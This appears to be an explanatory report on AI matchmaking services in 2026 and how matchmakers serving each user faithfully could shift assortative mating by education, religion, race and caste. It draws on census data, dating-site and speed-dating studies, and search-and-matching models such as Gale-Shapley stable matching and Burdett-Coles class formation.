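# How AI matchmaking that serves each user faithfully could change social structure

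## AI matchmakers and how similarity between partners is measured

An AI matchmaker is a system that learns what a person wants in a partner, usually through conversation, and then proposes people to meet. On conventional dating apps, users make the selection themselves, swiping to accept or reject one profile at a time. Couples pool incomes, raise children and merge their circles of friends, so who pairs with whom affects how money and opportunity spread through a population. A widely used matchmaker could change who pairs with whom, even while giving each user what they asked for.

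In a hypothetical town of 100 single women and 100 single men, half of each group have a university degree. If they meet through work and friends, they form 100 couples, and in 70 of those either both partners have a degree or neither does. If they all use an AI matchmaker instead and ask for a partner with the same level of education, all 100 couples match on education: 50 have two graduates and 50 have none. If they ask instead for a partner who shares their views on having children and on hiking, and those views are unrelated to education in this town, only about 50 couples match on education and the rest have one graduate. Users get what they asked for in both cases, but the town becomes more divided by education in the first and less divided in the second. This report calls such a change an aggregate effect, meaning a change in a population-level pattern, such as intermarriage or inequality,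 that no single user chose.

### AI matchmaking in late 2026

Dating companies have turned to AI while their main business shrinks. *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, had 13.3 million paying users in mid-2026, 6% fewer than a year earlier, and that Bumble's paying users fell 16.4% to 3.2 million. Users complain of endless choice and of conversations that go nowhere. Liesel Sharabi, who studies dating technology at Arizona State University, told Sataua that a good enough algorithm could show someone five profiles, one of which would lead to a date, and make swiping unnecessary.

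A few start-ups already work roughly like that. Known, which launched in San Francisco in February 2026 (SFist, 2026), has no swiping. A new user first talks to an AI voice by phone for about half an hour (Song, *AI Dating App*, 2026). It asks about jobs, hobbies, past relationships, religious views and the sort of partner the user wants, and the system analyzes hesitations, intonation and laughter along with the answers. The user then uploads photos, and Known proposes one person at a time. If both people accept, they can go on a date for a $15 fee. The app chooses the time and restaurant and makes the reservation, and the two can message each other only from the morning of the date.

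Early users report mixed results. Marie Lansley, a San Franciscan whose experience opens the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026), waited weeks for a match, received a written summary of why the two might be compatible, and decided that the man was not her type. Erica Solberg, a 32-year-old in San Diego, told reporters that she might have rejected her first match if she had seen him on Hinge, but found that they had a lot in common. That relationship went no further, but a second introduction led to a four-hour conversation and another date. Two anecdotes can't show how accurate the matching is, but Solberg's first match was someone she might have screened out herself. If that happened often, curated introductions would change who meets whom.

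Joey, another service in use, interviews people by phone and makes introductions by text message. The reporter who tried it for Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) had to say how much politics mattered in her relationships, what time she had got up and how often she had talked with her family that week. Sitch is live in New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Chicago and Austin, according to its App Store listing. It sends introductions with photos, some background and a reason for the pairing, and asks users for notes on what worked and what didn't.

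The large dating apps have mostly added AI to their existing products. By June 2026, Tinder had a feature called Chemistry that suggests profiles suited to a user's interests (ABC News, *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano*, 2026). Facebook Dating introduced an AI assistant in September 2025 to reduce "swipe fatigue" (Paoli, *Meta’s Facebook introduced a dating AI bot to alleviate ‘swipe fatigue’*, 2025). Grindr has gone further with Edge, a recently launched premium tier that assesses compatibility between profiles and recommends dates. Edge costs $120 a month, compared with $15 to $50 for most app add-ons (Marketplace, *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users*, 2026).

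Two of the best-known projects had not launched when last reported on. Bumble is building Bee, an AI system that would learn a user's values, goals and communication style through private conversations, recommend matches and tell both people why it had paired them. In March 2026 the company said Bee would run a separate service called Dates, which would offer a few chosen matches instead of a feed of profiles. In August it postponed the launch until early 2027. Its chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, also lowered expectations, telling analysts that "Bee is not replacing the swipe," as Sataua reports. Overtone, from Hinge's founder Justin McLeod, promises voice-based introductions with no profiles or feeds. In mid-August it had a waitlist, $18 million from investors including Match Group, and a plan to open in "select locations" before the end of the year, according to *Dating Appdates (Aug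 '26)* (Fullerton, 2026).

A general personal agent that already handles someone's calendar, mail and messages could also, in principle, look for a partner across every service at once, and it would know far more about its user than a half-hour interview can reveal. But ABC News found that people who use general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude for dating mostly have them draft messages to matches and interpret the replies. By then, the user or other software has already chosen the match.

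### Whose aims the matchmaker serves

An individually aligned matchmaker is a system that proposes partners based only on the user's own preferences, with no hidden aim of its own or its maker's. It cannot guarantee anyone their first choice, because the other person also has preferences and can say no.

Dating companies have had other reasons. "When you open an app, they want you to keep swiping," Kathryn Coduto, who researches dating apps at Boston University, told Sataua. She also pointed out that a dating app succeeds for its users when they delete it. The business, however, needs people to keep logging in. Celeste Amadon, whose company Known competes with traditional dating apps, goes further in KTVU's *2 Stanford dropouts raise $10M to change the online dating world*, saying that those apps keep people on their screens to raise advertising revenue.

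When Spencer Rascoff took over Tinder in July 2025, he asked employees what success looked like. Those who had an answer often named the quarterly profit targets promised to investors, Umoh (2026) recounts in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*. Rascoff gave them a new measure called "sparks", which counts conversations between matched users that reach at least six exchanges. Tinder's analysis had linked such conversations to flirting and plans to meet. Sparks are surely closer to what users want than profit targets are, but they are still a proxy. A recommender designed to maximize them could favor people who chat well over people who would make good partners.

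Known's pricing only partly aligns its interests with its users'. It earns money when people go on dates, so it has less reason to keep them looking at a screen, but it still loses customers when couples stay together.

These conflicts between user and company are real, and much of the criticism of dating apps concerns them. But resolving them would not solve the puzzle of the town. The imaginary matchmaker there had no hidden aim or revenue target, and the educational divide still widened or narrowed depending on what people asked for. The question from here on is therefore how a society changes if matchmakers really are individually aligned.

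### Assortative mating and the random-matching benchmark

Assortative mating means that partners resemble each other on some trait more often than they would if paired at random. It is specific to each trait, so a population can pair off strongly by religion and hardly at all by height. Homophily is the broader tendency of social ties of any kind, including friendships and work contacts, to link similar people.

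Resemblance between partners must be compared with random pairing because some of it arises by chance. If nine people in ten belong to one religion, most couples will share a religion even if nobody considers it when choosing a partner. The random-matching benchmark is the pairing pattern expected if people paired without regard to the trait, given how common each value of the trait is. For any one category, the expected share of couples with both partners in it is the share of men in it multiplied by the share of women in it. In the invented town, the benchmark was 50 couples in 100, so the 70 that formed through work and friends already showed assortative mating.

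AI matchmakers are too new and too small to have affected marriage statistics much, so a real example has to use earlier data. *Marry Your Like*, by Greenwood, Guner and colleagues, uses United States census data to sort husbands and wives aged 25 to 54 into five levels of education. The table below gives the 2005 figures from the revised version of the paper. The first four columns of numbers are percentages of all the married couples, and the column for random pairing is the husbands' share multiplied by the wives' share.

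| Education | Husbands | Wives | Both spouses at this level | Both, under random pairing | Actual ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 8.4 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.59 | 6.6 |
| High school | 34.6 | 32.9 | 19.2 | 11.38 | 1.7 |
| Some college | 22.1 | 24.2 | 8.8 | 5.35 | 1.6 |
| College | 21.8 | 24.1 | 10.4 | 5.25 | 2.0 |
| Post-college | 13.2 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 1.56 | 3.4 |

Adding up the couples who share a level gives the actual figure:

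0.039 + 0.192 + 0.088 + 0.104 + 0.053 = 0.476

The same sum under random pairing is:

(0.084 × 0.070) + (0.346 × 0.329) + (0.221 × 0.242) + (0.218 × 0.241) + (0.132 × 0.118) ≈ 0.2413

About 47.6% of couples had the same level of education, compared with about 24.1% expected under random pairing, so such couples were about 1.97 times as common (0.476 ÷ 0.2413). The excess was greatest at the two ends of the educational scale. Marriages between two people who had not finished high school were more than six times as common as under random pairing, and marriages between two people with postgraduate education were more than three times as common.

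The random-pairing benchmark is useful for comparing periods because the share of couples with the same education level depends partly on how many people have each level. In 1960, about 54% of American couples shared an education level. Nearly half of husbands and over 40% of wives had not finished high school, so random pairing alone would have matched about 33% of couples. The ratio of actual to random matches was therefore about 1.62. By 2005, the percentage of couples who shared an education level had fallen, but the ratio had risen to 1.97, so the lower percentage doesn't show that Americans had become less inclined to marry their educational equals.

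Even the ratio changes when the distribution of education changes. To account for this, Greenwood and colleagues adjusted the 1960 table to 2005 education levels while keeping its underlying pattern of who married whom. In the adjusted table, 44% of couples have the same level of education, compared with the 48% observed in 2005. Dividing 44% by the 2005 benchmark gives about 1.83, so perhaps half of the rise in the ratio, or a little more, came from changes in how much schooling people had. Similarly, if the ratio rises after AI matchmaking spreads, the cause might be changes in education rather than the matchmaking.

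The ratio also treats a marriage between neighboring levels of education the same as one between a postgraduate and someone who did not finish high school. In the 2005 table, only about 14% of couples were at least two levels apart, compared with about 39% under random pairing. Much of the sorting therefore comes from how rarely people marry across wide gaps in education. Measures that account for the order of the levels reflect this. One that Greenwood and colleagues used, Kendall's tau, compares couples two at a time to measure how consistently the more educated husband has the more educated wife. It was also higher in 2005 than in 1960.

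The table covers existing marriages, many of them decades old, so the effects of a new way of meeting would appear first among new couples and only slowly in figures like these. It also leaves out single people, though a matchmaker might change who finds a partner at all. A high ratio also doesn't imply a large effect on incomes. Greenwood and colleagues found that random pairing would have reduced household inequality only slightly.

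### Three kinds of preference

A ratio of 1.97 could result from very different preferences among the people who married. Some preferences amount to a shared ranking, as when everyone wants a richer partner. A matchmaker cannot give everyone a richer partner. If only wealth mattered, the richest man and the richest woman would accept each other, the next richest man and woman would settle for each other, and so on down. Partners would then be close in wealth even though nobody had asked for a partner of similar wealth.

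People who prefer similarity want partners like themselves, so different people want different partners. A devout Catholic who wants another devout Catholic does not compete with an atheist who wants an atheist, and a matchmaker can satisfy both. Doing so directly raises the ratio for religion. The effect on the ratio for education depends on whether religious and secular people differ in schooling, just as it depended on who likes hiking in the town example.

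Idiosyncratic taste is a liking for a particular person that general traits do not predict, such as enjoying the way they tell a story. If people chose partners only on this basis, the ratio would move toward 1 for every trait, provided the matchmaker searched the whole population and not just people's existing social circles. Most people presumably have all three kinds of preference. For example, someone might want a partner with a good job, the same faith and a sense of humor that suits her. The effect on the wider pattern depends on which of these preferences people give up first.

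## Why partners resemble each other

A preference for similar partners is only one reason that couples resemble each other. People also marry the people they meet, most of whom live, study or work in the same places as they do. And when everyone wants the same partners, people tend to end up with someone about as desirable as they are. Preference, opportunity and competition can each produce the same set of couples.

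In the imaginary town, where half of the residents are graduates, 70 of the 100 couples matched on education when people met through work and friends. Suppose that 40 of the 100 couples included someone who insisted on a partner with the same education, and the other 60 formed without regard to education. All 40 would match, and so would about half of the 60, making about 70. Suppose instead that nobody cared about education, but seven in ten of the people each resident met had the same education as the resident. About 70 couples would again match.

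Competition could lead to the same number. Suppose everyone can meet everyone and wants the richest partner who will accept them. The richer 50 men then pair with the richer 50 women, and the poorer men with the poorer women. If 41 of the richer 50 on each side are graduates, and wealth within each half is unrelated to education, the chance that a couple matches on education is 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70.

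If limited opportunity caused the resemblance, a matchmaker that gave every resident access to the whole town would reduce the number of matching couples to about 50. If preference or competition caused it, the number would stay near 70. The effect of AI matchmaking therefore depends on which cause matters most, and this may differ from trait to trait.

### Preferences in online dating

To measure preferences, researchers need to know whom people passed over as well as whom they chose. Marriage records don't show who was passed over, but dating site logs do. *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) analyzed the activity of 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003, excluding users who said they wanted something casual. The logs recorded every profile a user opened and whether the user then sent a first email.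 If a man opened two profiles and wrote to only one of the women, the researchers inferred that he preferred her. They used about 440,000 decisions about whether to write to estimate how much each trait raised or lowered the chance of a first email.

Even the least attractive users wrote more often to more attractive people, although 71% of men's first emails and 56% of women's got no reply. These estimates would be misleading if people wrote only to those they expected to answer, but they barely changed when the researchers took the chance of a reply into account.

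Some of the preferences amounted to a shared ranking, since both sexes favored good looks and higher incomes, although women gave income more weight than men did. Users also preferred people similar to themselves. They favored people of about their own age and of the same religion, and parents favored other parents. Both sexes preferred a partner with a similar level of education, although women liked educated men in general. *Gender Differences in Mate Selection* (Fisman, Iyengar and colleagues, 2006) similarly found in a speed-dating experiment that men did not value a woman's intelligence or ambition when it exceeded their own.

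Racial preferences were strong. The table below converts Hitsch and colleagues' estimates for white users into the odds of writing to a profile, relative to an otherwise identical white profile. Users wrote to only about one in ten of the profiles they opened, so these odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities.

| Profile opened | Odds that a white man wrote | Odds that a white woman wrote |
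|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asian | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Black women also wrote to white men much less readily than to Black men. For Black men and for Asian users of both sexes, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether they had a preference. Fisman and colleagues likewise found that women gave more weight to race than men did.

### Simulated couples and real ones

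Hitsch and colleagues then tested whether these preferences alone could reproduce real couples. They ranked potential partners for each user and computed stable matchings, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Everyone in the simulation can reach everyone else, so any resemblance between simulated partners must come from preferences or competition.

The researchers first compared the simulated couples with pairs on the site who had exchanged contact details or written something like "let's meet". They then reweighted the users to resemble the general population of the two cities and compared the simulated couples with married ones. The table shows correlations between partners, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The figures for height and looks in marriages are ranges from earlier, smaller studies.

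| Trait | Pairs on the site | Simulated pairs | Married couples | Simulated marriages, with individual tastes | Simulated marriages, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.31–0.63 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.34–0.54 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

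The simulation came close to the real online pairs on most traits. It did much worse on education in marriages, predicting a correlation of 0.19 between spouses when the actual correlation was 0.60. One explanation Hitsch and colleagues suggested is that people spend much of their lives among others who have similar schooling, so they have fewer chances to meet people with different schooling.

That conclusion depends on how one interprets choices that the recorded traits don't explain. A man may write to one woman and ignore another whose profile lists the same age, height, education and income. If he did so because of an idiosyncratic taste, the simulation should include that taste, and the correlation between partners' education is then 0.19. If he chose carelessly and would correct the mistake before marrying, the simulation should leave it out. The correlation then rises to 0.53, and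 preferences and competition can account for most of the resemblance in real marriages.

Hitsch and colleagues could not determine which interpretation was right. The version without individual tastes is somewhat suspect because it left an unrealistic share of simulated users single. A typical run produced only 434 couples, compared with 3,240 when tastes were included, and none of its runs matched an Asian man with a partner. But some of the unexplained choices were surely mistakes, so the truth probably lies between the two versions.

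The evidence for preference is clearer for race. In the two cities, 72% of married Black men had a Black wife, 10.7 times the share expected under random pairing. In the simulation with individual tastes, the share was 43%. Removing only racial preferences lowered it to 9%, not far above the random benchmark of 6%. Preferences about income, education and other traits therefore did little to produce same-race couples. The difference between 43% and 72% could come from segregation in daily life, or from differences in preferences between the site's users and the general population.

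### Strong caste preferences with little effect on other traits

*Marry for What?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) found that people who insist on a partner from their own group need not give up something else, such as education or income. The researchers interviewed 783 families who had placed matrimonial advertisements in a large Bengali newspaper in 2002 and 2003. Families showed them letters they had received and said which ones they planned to pursue, so the researchers saw essentially the same information as the families did. A year later, the researchers asked whom the sons and daughters had married.

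Other things being equal, families looking for a groom were 13 percentage points more likely to pursue a letter from their own caste, and families looking for a bride were 17 points more likely. These effects are large, since families pursued only about 28% of letters on average. They mostly wanted their own caste rather than a higher one, and roughly a third seemed not to care about caste at all.

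Banerjee and colleagues also used the estimated preferences to simulate stable matchings, in which 93% of couples belonged to the same caste. The actual figure was about 70%, partly because some of the children had found their own partners. When the researchers removed caste from the preferences, the simulated share fell to 20%, but couples changed little in other ways. The share with equal education rose from 56% to 60%, the correlation in education rose from 0.39 to 0.47, and the average age difference stayed at about six years.

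The balance between the groups explains this. If two castes each have as many educated men as educated women, an educated woman who wants an educated husband from her own caste can find one, so ruling out the other caste only shortens her list of candidates. But if everyone wanted to marry into the higher caste, its members could ask for something in return. An educated man from the lower caste might accept a less educated wife from the higher caste, and some couples would then differ in education because of caste.

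Among the simulated couples, people who married within their caste did not have measurably worse spouses than similar people who married outside it. There was a trade-off for education, which nearly everyone values. Men with more educated wives tended to have wives who were older and less likely to be described as very beautiful. The families were mostly urban, highly educated and from castes with similar mixes of men and women. In a small community with few educated men, an educated woman who insisted on marrying within the community might have to give up much more.

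A user who asks an AI matchmaker for someone of the same caste or faith may also lose little by it if the group is large and balanced, and so would have little reason to relax the request. The matchmaker could then keep groups apart very effectively while barely changing who marries whom by education.

### The people one happens to meet

Speed dating lets researchers observe people's choices when they have no control over whom they meet. Belot and Francesconi (2011), in *Dating Preferences and Meeting Opportunities in Mate Choice Decisions*, studied 84 events that a British agency held in 2004 and 2005, with about 1,800 men and 1,800 women in total. At a typical event, 22 men and 22 women talked in pairs for three minutes each. Participants did not know beforehand who would attend. Afterward they told the agency whom they wanted to see again, and they could name as many people as they liked.

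The traits that participants reported explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in individual choices. Having similar levels of education raised the chance of a proposal by about two percentage points. To see how much depended on who attended, Belot and Francesconi compared events using this equation:

P = a + b × A

If men choose without regard to education, the share of graduates among the women who receive proposals should, on average, equal the share among all the women at the event. The researchers tested this opportunity-only model on six traits for each sex and could not reject it in eight of the 12 cases. The exceptions were age for both sexes, smoking when women chose and education when men chose.

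In *Can anyone be 'the' one?*, an earlier version of the study, Belot and Francesconi (2007) estimated how much opportunity and preference each affected demand for partners. Opportunity accounted for more than two-thirds of the estimated variation in demand by education, occupation and smoking. Preference mattered more for age than for those traits, but it never outweighed opportunity.

These shares do not mean that opportunity causes two-thirds of the resemblance between spouses. Participants were choosing whom to meet again after three minutes, not whom to marry, and mild preferences can have a larger effect as couples get to know each other. The participants were also self-selected. About two-thirds had a degree, compared with a fifth of single people in a national survey, and some may have come because they expected to meet graduates. Comparing averages can also hide preferences, because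 if graduates like graduates and other people like non-graduates, the two preferences can partly cancel out. But for traits other than age and smoking, Belot and Francesconi found no sign that the mix of people choosing affected who received proposals.

### Colleges as places to meet a partner

Education is the trait for which opportunity seems most likely to matter, because schools and universities bring together people with similar schooling at an age when many are looking for a partner. According to Belot and Francesconi, Nielsen and Svarer found in Danish administrative records that people's tendency to marry someone from the same educational institution or one nearby explained about half of the systematic sorting by education.

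Students may marry each other because they meet easily, in which case a tool that makes other people equally easy to meet would weaken that result. Or people with similar tastes may choose the same colleges and would have found each other attractive anywhere. Nielsen and Svarer considered both explanations possible. Evidence from film stars gives some support to the second. Film stars rarely went to school together, and they aren't separated by education in their workplaces or earnings. Yet Bruze's 2011 study found that they strongly tend to marry people with similar schooling. Film stars are an unusual group, however, and the people they meet outside work may be similar to them.

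Dating sites show whom people choose when they can easily contact anyone in their city. *Structure of online dating markets in US cities* (Bruch and Newman, 2019) analyzed messages on a popular American site in January 2014. Nationally, people mostly exchanged messages with others in their region. Within each of four cities, New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle, an algorithm sorted users into four groups whose members wrote mainly to others in the same group. The groups differed most clearly in age, and ethnicity also affected who was in each group. About 57% of first messages stayed within a group, but among pairs who wrote to each other, about 75% were in the same group. People evidently kept to their own group more when replying than when writing first.

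### Similar couples without a preference for similarity

If everyone wants a richer partner, competition is enough to pair people of similar wealth, even if they have no preference for similarity and their social circles are wide. When meeting people takes time, though, they will not hold out for an exact equal. According to Belot and Francesconi, Burdett and Coles showed mathematically in 1997 that the population then splits into classes. People at the top accept anyone above a certain level, those just below them do the same among themselves, and so on down.

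Pairing by overall rank also makes partners similar on traits that contribute to rank. Suppose partners always have exactly the same rank, and education affects who pairs with whom only through rank. Let r₁ be the correlation between education and rank among men, and r₂ the same correlation among women. The correlation between partners' education is then:

r₁ × r₂

If education correlates with desirability at 0.5 among both men and women, partners' education will correlate at 0.25 even if nobody prefers a partner with similar schooling. To reach the 0.60 found among married couples in Boston and San Diego, both correlations would have to be about 0.77. Education is unlikely to predict desirability that well, so competition alone probably does not explain all of the similarity.

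Messages can show whether people compete in this way. *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (Bruch and Newman, 2018) ranked the men and women in the same four cities by desirability. A person's score depended on how many first messages they received and how desirable the senders were. One 30-year-old woman in New York received 1,504 messages in a month, while most users received a handful at most. Men with more education tended to be more desirable. Women with an undergraduate degree tended to be the most desirable, and those with a postgraduate degree somewhat less so. This is another reason to doubt that rank explains most educational sorting.

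On average, men wrote to women 26% further up the ranking than themselves, and women wrote to men 23% further up. But the higher someone aimed, the less likely they were to get a reply. Men were more than twice as likely to hear back from women less desirable than themselves as from more desirable ones. We would expect this pattern if people competed for partners, aiming somewhat above their own rank and moving back toward it after being rejected. However, the most common choice was someone of about the same rank, so users seem to have adjusted to their own position before being rejected.

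Competition can also lead people to trade one trait for another. In the oldest of the four groups in Chicago, Black women were on average more than eight years younger than white women. Bruch and Newman (2019) suggested that this may reflect how men on dating sites rate Black women. The families in Bengal mostly preferred their own caste, but when men share a ranking of racial groups, it can put some women at a disadvantage that being younger then offsets.

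Other evidence points to weaker competition. When Hitsch and colleagues removed the preferences for similarity from their simulation and kept the shared rankings, every correlation between partners fell below 0.10. They also calculated that with about 1,500 candidates and identical preferences, the average user would end up 750 places below their first choice. With the estimated preferences, the average was only 36 places for men and 28 for women, because different people wanted different partners. Herrenbrueck, Xia and colleagues (2018) similarly found that attraction in speed dating was mostly "in the eye of the beholder" and tended to be mutual.

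The stage of courtship may explain part of the disagreement. Bruch and Newman noted that people seem to agree most about who is attractive when they know little about one another. A first message depends on a few photos and lines of text, while speed daters have heard each other talk. If that is right, an AI matchmaker that learns about people through conversation might produce less competition than a feed of photos, although none of these studies tested such a matchmaker.

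### What would change if people could meet more widely

Where partners resemble each other because they had few chances to meet different people, access to more people should reduce the resemblance. The largest changes would be in traits that schools and workplaces sort people by but that users care little about when choosing a partner. Occupation is probably one such trait, and education may be another. Hitsch and colleagues suggested in 2010 that sorting by education could decline if online dating became a common way to meet. But an AI matchmaker also decides which of the available people a user meets. If it screens candidates by education because users ask it to, users in a city of millions can end up meeting as narrow a range of people as they would at a university.

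Where people want similar partners, wider access to potential partners should preserve or increase the resemblance within couples. Members of small groups would probably change their behavior most. Someone who wants to marry within a small faith might know only three eligible people in town and end up marrying outside it, whereas a matchmaker covering the country could offer hundreds. The strong same-race preferences on American dating sites suggest that access alone would do little to increase intermarriage, and might reduce it among people who would once have compromised on that preference.

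Where people compete for the same partners, access to more people should make couples more closely matched in desirability. Highly desirable people could find each other instead of settling for the best person in their own circle. Couples would also become more alike in the traits that contribute to desirability, such as looks and income.

The simulations of Boston and San Diego give a rough range for how far a matchmaker could lower the correlation between partners' education, since everyone in them could reach everyone else. The correlation could fall from 0.60 toward 0.19 if most of the choices that recorded traits cannot explain reflect real individual tastes that a matchmaker can learn. It might fall only to about 0.53 if most of those choices were mistakes that a good matchmaker would prevent.

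## How cheaper search changes who pairs with whom

An AI matchmaker can change who pairs with whom even if everyone's preferences stay the same, because it reduces the time, money and effort needed to meet and assess each new candidate. People who would like a partner of their own religion may settle for someone else if finding one takes too many evenings. If the search takes fewer evenings, the same people may keep looking.

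### Two groups and a cost per meeting

Suppose that the single people in a town belong in equal numbers to two religions. Everyone wants a partner, and a partner from their own group is worth an extra amount, b. Each meeting costs c. People meet at random, so half of the candidates belong to their own group, and finding one takes two meetings on average. Someone who has just met a person from the other group can accept, or can spend about 2c more to gain b. They hold out if:

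b > 2c

Suppose everyone values sharing a religion with their partner at $100 (b = $100), and half the people they meet share theirs. Holding out for a partner of the same religion then takes two meetings on average. If each meeting costs $60, holding out costs $120, so people accept the first person they meet, and half of couples share a religion, as under random pairing. If the cost falls to $40, holding out costs only $80, so everyone does it and all couples share a religion, although nobody has become more attached to their faith. Cutting the cost of a meeting from $100 to $60, or from $40 to $5, would not change who pairs with whom.

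The jump is sudden because b is the same for everyone. If b varies evenly across the population from nothing to $100, only the fifth of people whose b is above $80 hold out for a partner of their own religion when a meeting costs $40. A meeting between people of different religions leads to a couple if neither is holding out. The change is then gradual, as the table shows. The table assumes that new singles replace those who pair off, so the mix of people looking stays the same.

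| Cost of a meeting | Share of people who hold out | Couples who share a religion |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0% | 50% |
| $40 | 20% | 61% |
| $25 | 50% | 80% |
| $10 | 80% | 96% |

Suppose instead that the groups differ in size, with 90% of singles in one religion and 10% in the other, and that b is again $100 for everyone. Members of the majority need about 1.1 meetings on average to find a partner from their own group, while members of the minority need ten. The majority hold out for their own group once a meeting costs less than $90, and the minority only once it costs less than $10. Because a couple needs two willing people, mixed couples disappear as soon as the majority hold out, whatever the minority want.

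Across the town, the share of couples with the same religion rises only from 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) to 100%, which is 1.22 times the rate under random pairing. For members of the minority, however, the chance of pairing with someone of their own religion rises from 10% to 100%. When a meeting cost $100, they paired with the first person they met, and a one-in-ten chance of sharing a religion was worth $10, for a net cost of $90. At $50 a meeting, they need ten meetings on average, which cost $500, and they gain $100 from sharing a religion, for a net cost of $400. They are much worse off even though each meeting costs half as much, and they come out ahead only when a meeting costs less than $19. Some would presumably give up and stay single.

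The example leaves out traits other than religion, though people may prefer a kind, funny outsider to an own-group partner who is neither. It also leaves out how the mix of singles would change if one group paired off faster than the other. And it assumes random introductions, whereas an AI matchmaker could ask about religion first and propose only own-group candidates. Holding out for one would then take no extra meetings, so even someone for whom b is $1 would have no reason to meet outsiders. Where there are enough candidates, filtering could therefore separate groups more than a lower price per meeting would.

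### Pairing without search costs

To predict the effects of easier search, economists start with a model in which everyone already knows every candidate. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that such a model always has at least one stable matching. *The Economics of the Family* explains that without stability, marriages either won't form or won't last, because some married people would rather be single or two people would both rather be with each other than with their current matches.

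Gale and Shapley also gave a procedure, called deferred acceptance, for finding a stable matching. Suppose Ann, Beth and Cara all rank Xavier first, Yusuf second and Zack third, and the men all rank the women in the order Ann, Beth, Cara. The women first propose to Xavier, who provisionally keeps Ann and turns down the other two. Beth and Cara then propose to Yusuf, who keeps Beth, and Cara proposes to Zack. The couples match rank for rank. Cara would rather have Xavier, but he would not leave Ann for her. If a man gets a better offer in a later round, he drops the woman he was keeping, and she proposes to the next man on her list. The provisional couples become final when no rejected woman has anyone left to ask.

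Some populations have several stable matchings. If Dana prefers Evan and Fay prefers George, but Evan prefers Fay and George prefers Dana, both ways of pairing the women with the men are stable. Whichever group proposes gets its first choices.

A stable matching is not necessarily the one that produces the most. The economist Gary Becker worked out in 1973 when pairing like with like maximizes what couples produce together, whether that is income, children or a pleasant home. The condition, as Chade, Eeckhout and Smith (2015) explain in *Search and Matching Models in Microeconomics*, is that the partners' traits are complements, so that a better partner adds more to someone who already ranks high. With two types, high and low, and f for a couple's output, sorting is efficient if:

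f(high, high) + f(low, low) > 2 × f(high, low)

Becker found that when everyone agrees on who is desirable and partners cannot compensate each other, people pair with others of similar rank, whether or not that produces the most in total. Suppose two high-ranked people produce 10 together, two low-ranked people 4, and a mixed couple 8. Two mixed couples then produce 16 in total, while a high-ranked couple and a low-ranked couple produce 14. But if partners always share equally, a high-ranked person gets 5 with a high-ranked partner and only 4 with a low-ranked one, so the high-ranked people choose each other. Mixed couples form only if partners can bargain, for example over money or housework. A low-ranked person could then offer a high-ranked partner 5.5 and keep 2.5, which is more than the 5 and 2 they would get in same-rank couples.

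### How shared rankings create classes

When everyone wants the same partners and search is costly, people sort into classes that can be calculated exactly. *Marriage and Class* (Burdett and Coles, 1997) treats the cost of search as time spent waiting. *Two-sided search and perfect segregation with fixed search costs* (Chade, 2001) finds the same pattern using a fixed cost per meeting, which makes the arithmetic easier.

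Rank people evenly from 0 to 1, and let a partner be worth exactly their rank. The most desirable woman can have anyone she meets. If she has a man of rank R in front of her, the chance that the next man is better is 1 − R, and he would then be better by (1 − R)/2 on average. She stops looking when this expected gain equals the cost of a meeting:

c = (1 − R)² / 2

If c is 0.02, R is 0.8, so she accepts any man above 0.8. Every woman whom the top men accept does the same, because these women all have the same choices. The top men reason the same way, so the top fifth of men and women marry only each other. The people just below the top fifth have no chance with them, so they do the same calculation among themselves and accept anyone above 0.6. The town splits into five classes whose members marry only each other, although nobody prefers a partner from their own class.

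Each class has a width of √(2c). If the cost of a meeting falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the classes become half as wide and their number doubles to ten. In *Long-Term Partnership Formation* (1999), Burdett and Coles note that as meetings become ever more frequent, the classes shrink until the highest-ranked woman marries the highest-ranked man, the second-ranked woman marries the second-ranked man, and so on.

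As search gets cheaper, some people become worse off along the way. Suppose the cost per meeting falls from 0.02 to 0.01125, so that the classes narrow from 0.2 to 0.15. Someone ranked 0.82 used to belong to the top class. Their partner would rank 0.9 on average and take five meetings to find, at a total cost of 0.1, for a net value of 0.8. Now the top class starts at 0.85, and its members refuse them. Their partner will rank about 0.775 and the search will cost 0.075, for a net value of 0.7. Those who stay in the top class gain because they no longer settle for someone ranked 0.82. *Marriage and the city* (Gautier, Svarer and Teulings, 2010) applies a similar model to cities, where singles meet faster. The most attractive singles are the choosiest, so they gain the most from frequent meetings and are the most willing to pay city house prices. By the same reasoning, they would gain the most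 from an AI matchmaker.

The pool of singles also adjusts, and this can make a town's history matter. Suppose that 10% of the people who become single are highly desirable. If everyone accepts everyone, they are also 10% of the people looking. If they accept only each other, they take longer to find partners and build up in the pool. Burdett and Coles showed that their share of the pool, s, then settles where:

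s² / (s² + (1 − s)²) = 0.10

The solution is 25%. Finding another highly desirable person now takes four meetings, when it would have taken ten in the mixed town. If such a partner is worth an extra $100 and a meeting costs $15, holding out costs $150 in the mixed town, so nobody does it, and $60 in the divided town, so all highly desirable people do. Both towns can persist with the same preferences and the same cost. In this model, a matchmaker that charged $8 a meeting for some years and then raised the price to $15 could leave the town divided for good. (The same build-up would soften the blow for the religious minority in the earlier example, who would need about four meetings instead of ten.)

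### What happens as search costs vanish

Hiroyuki Adachi proved in 2003 that as search costs approach zero, the couples that form approach a stable matching in Gale and Shapley's sense. This suggests a simple way to forecast the effects of AI matchmaking, by finding the stable matching and expecting society to move toward it. Hitsch and colleagues' simulated couples in Boston and San Diego are a forecast of this sort.

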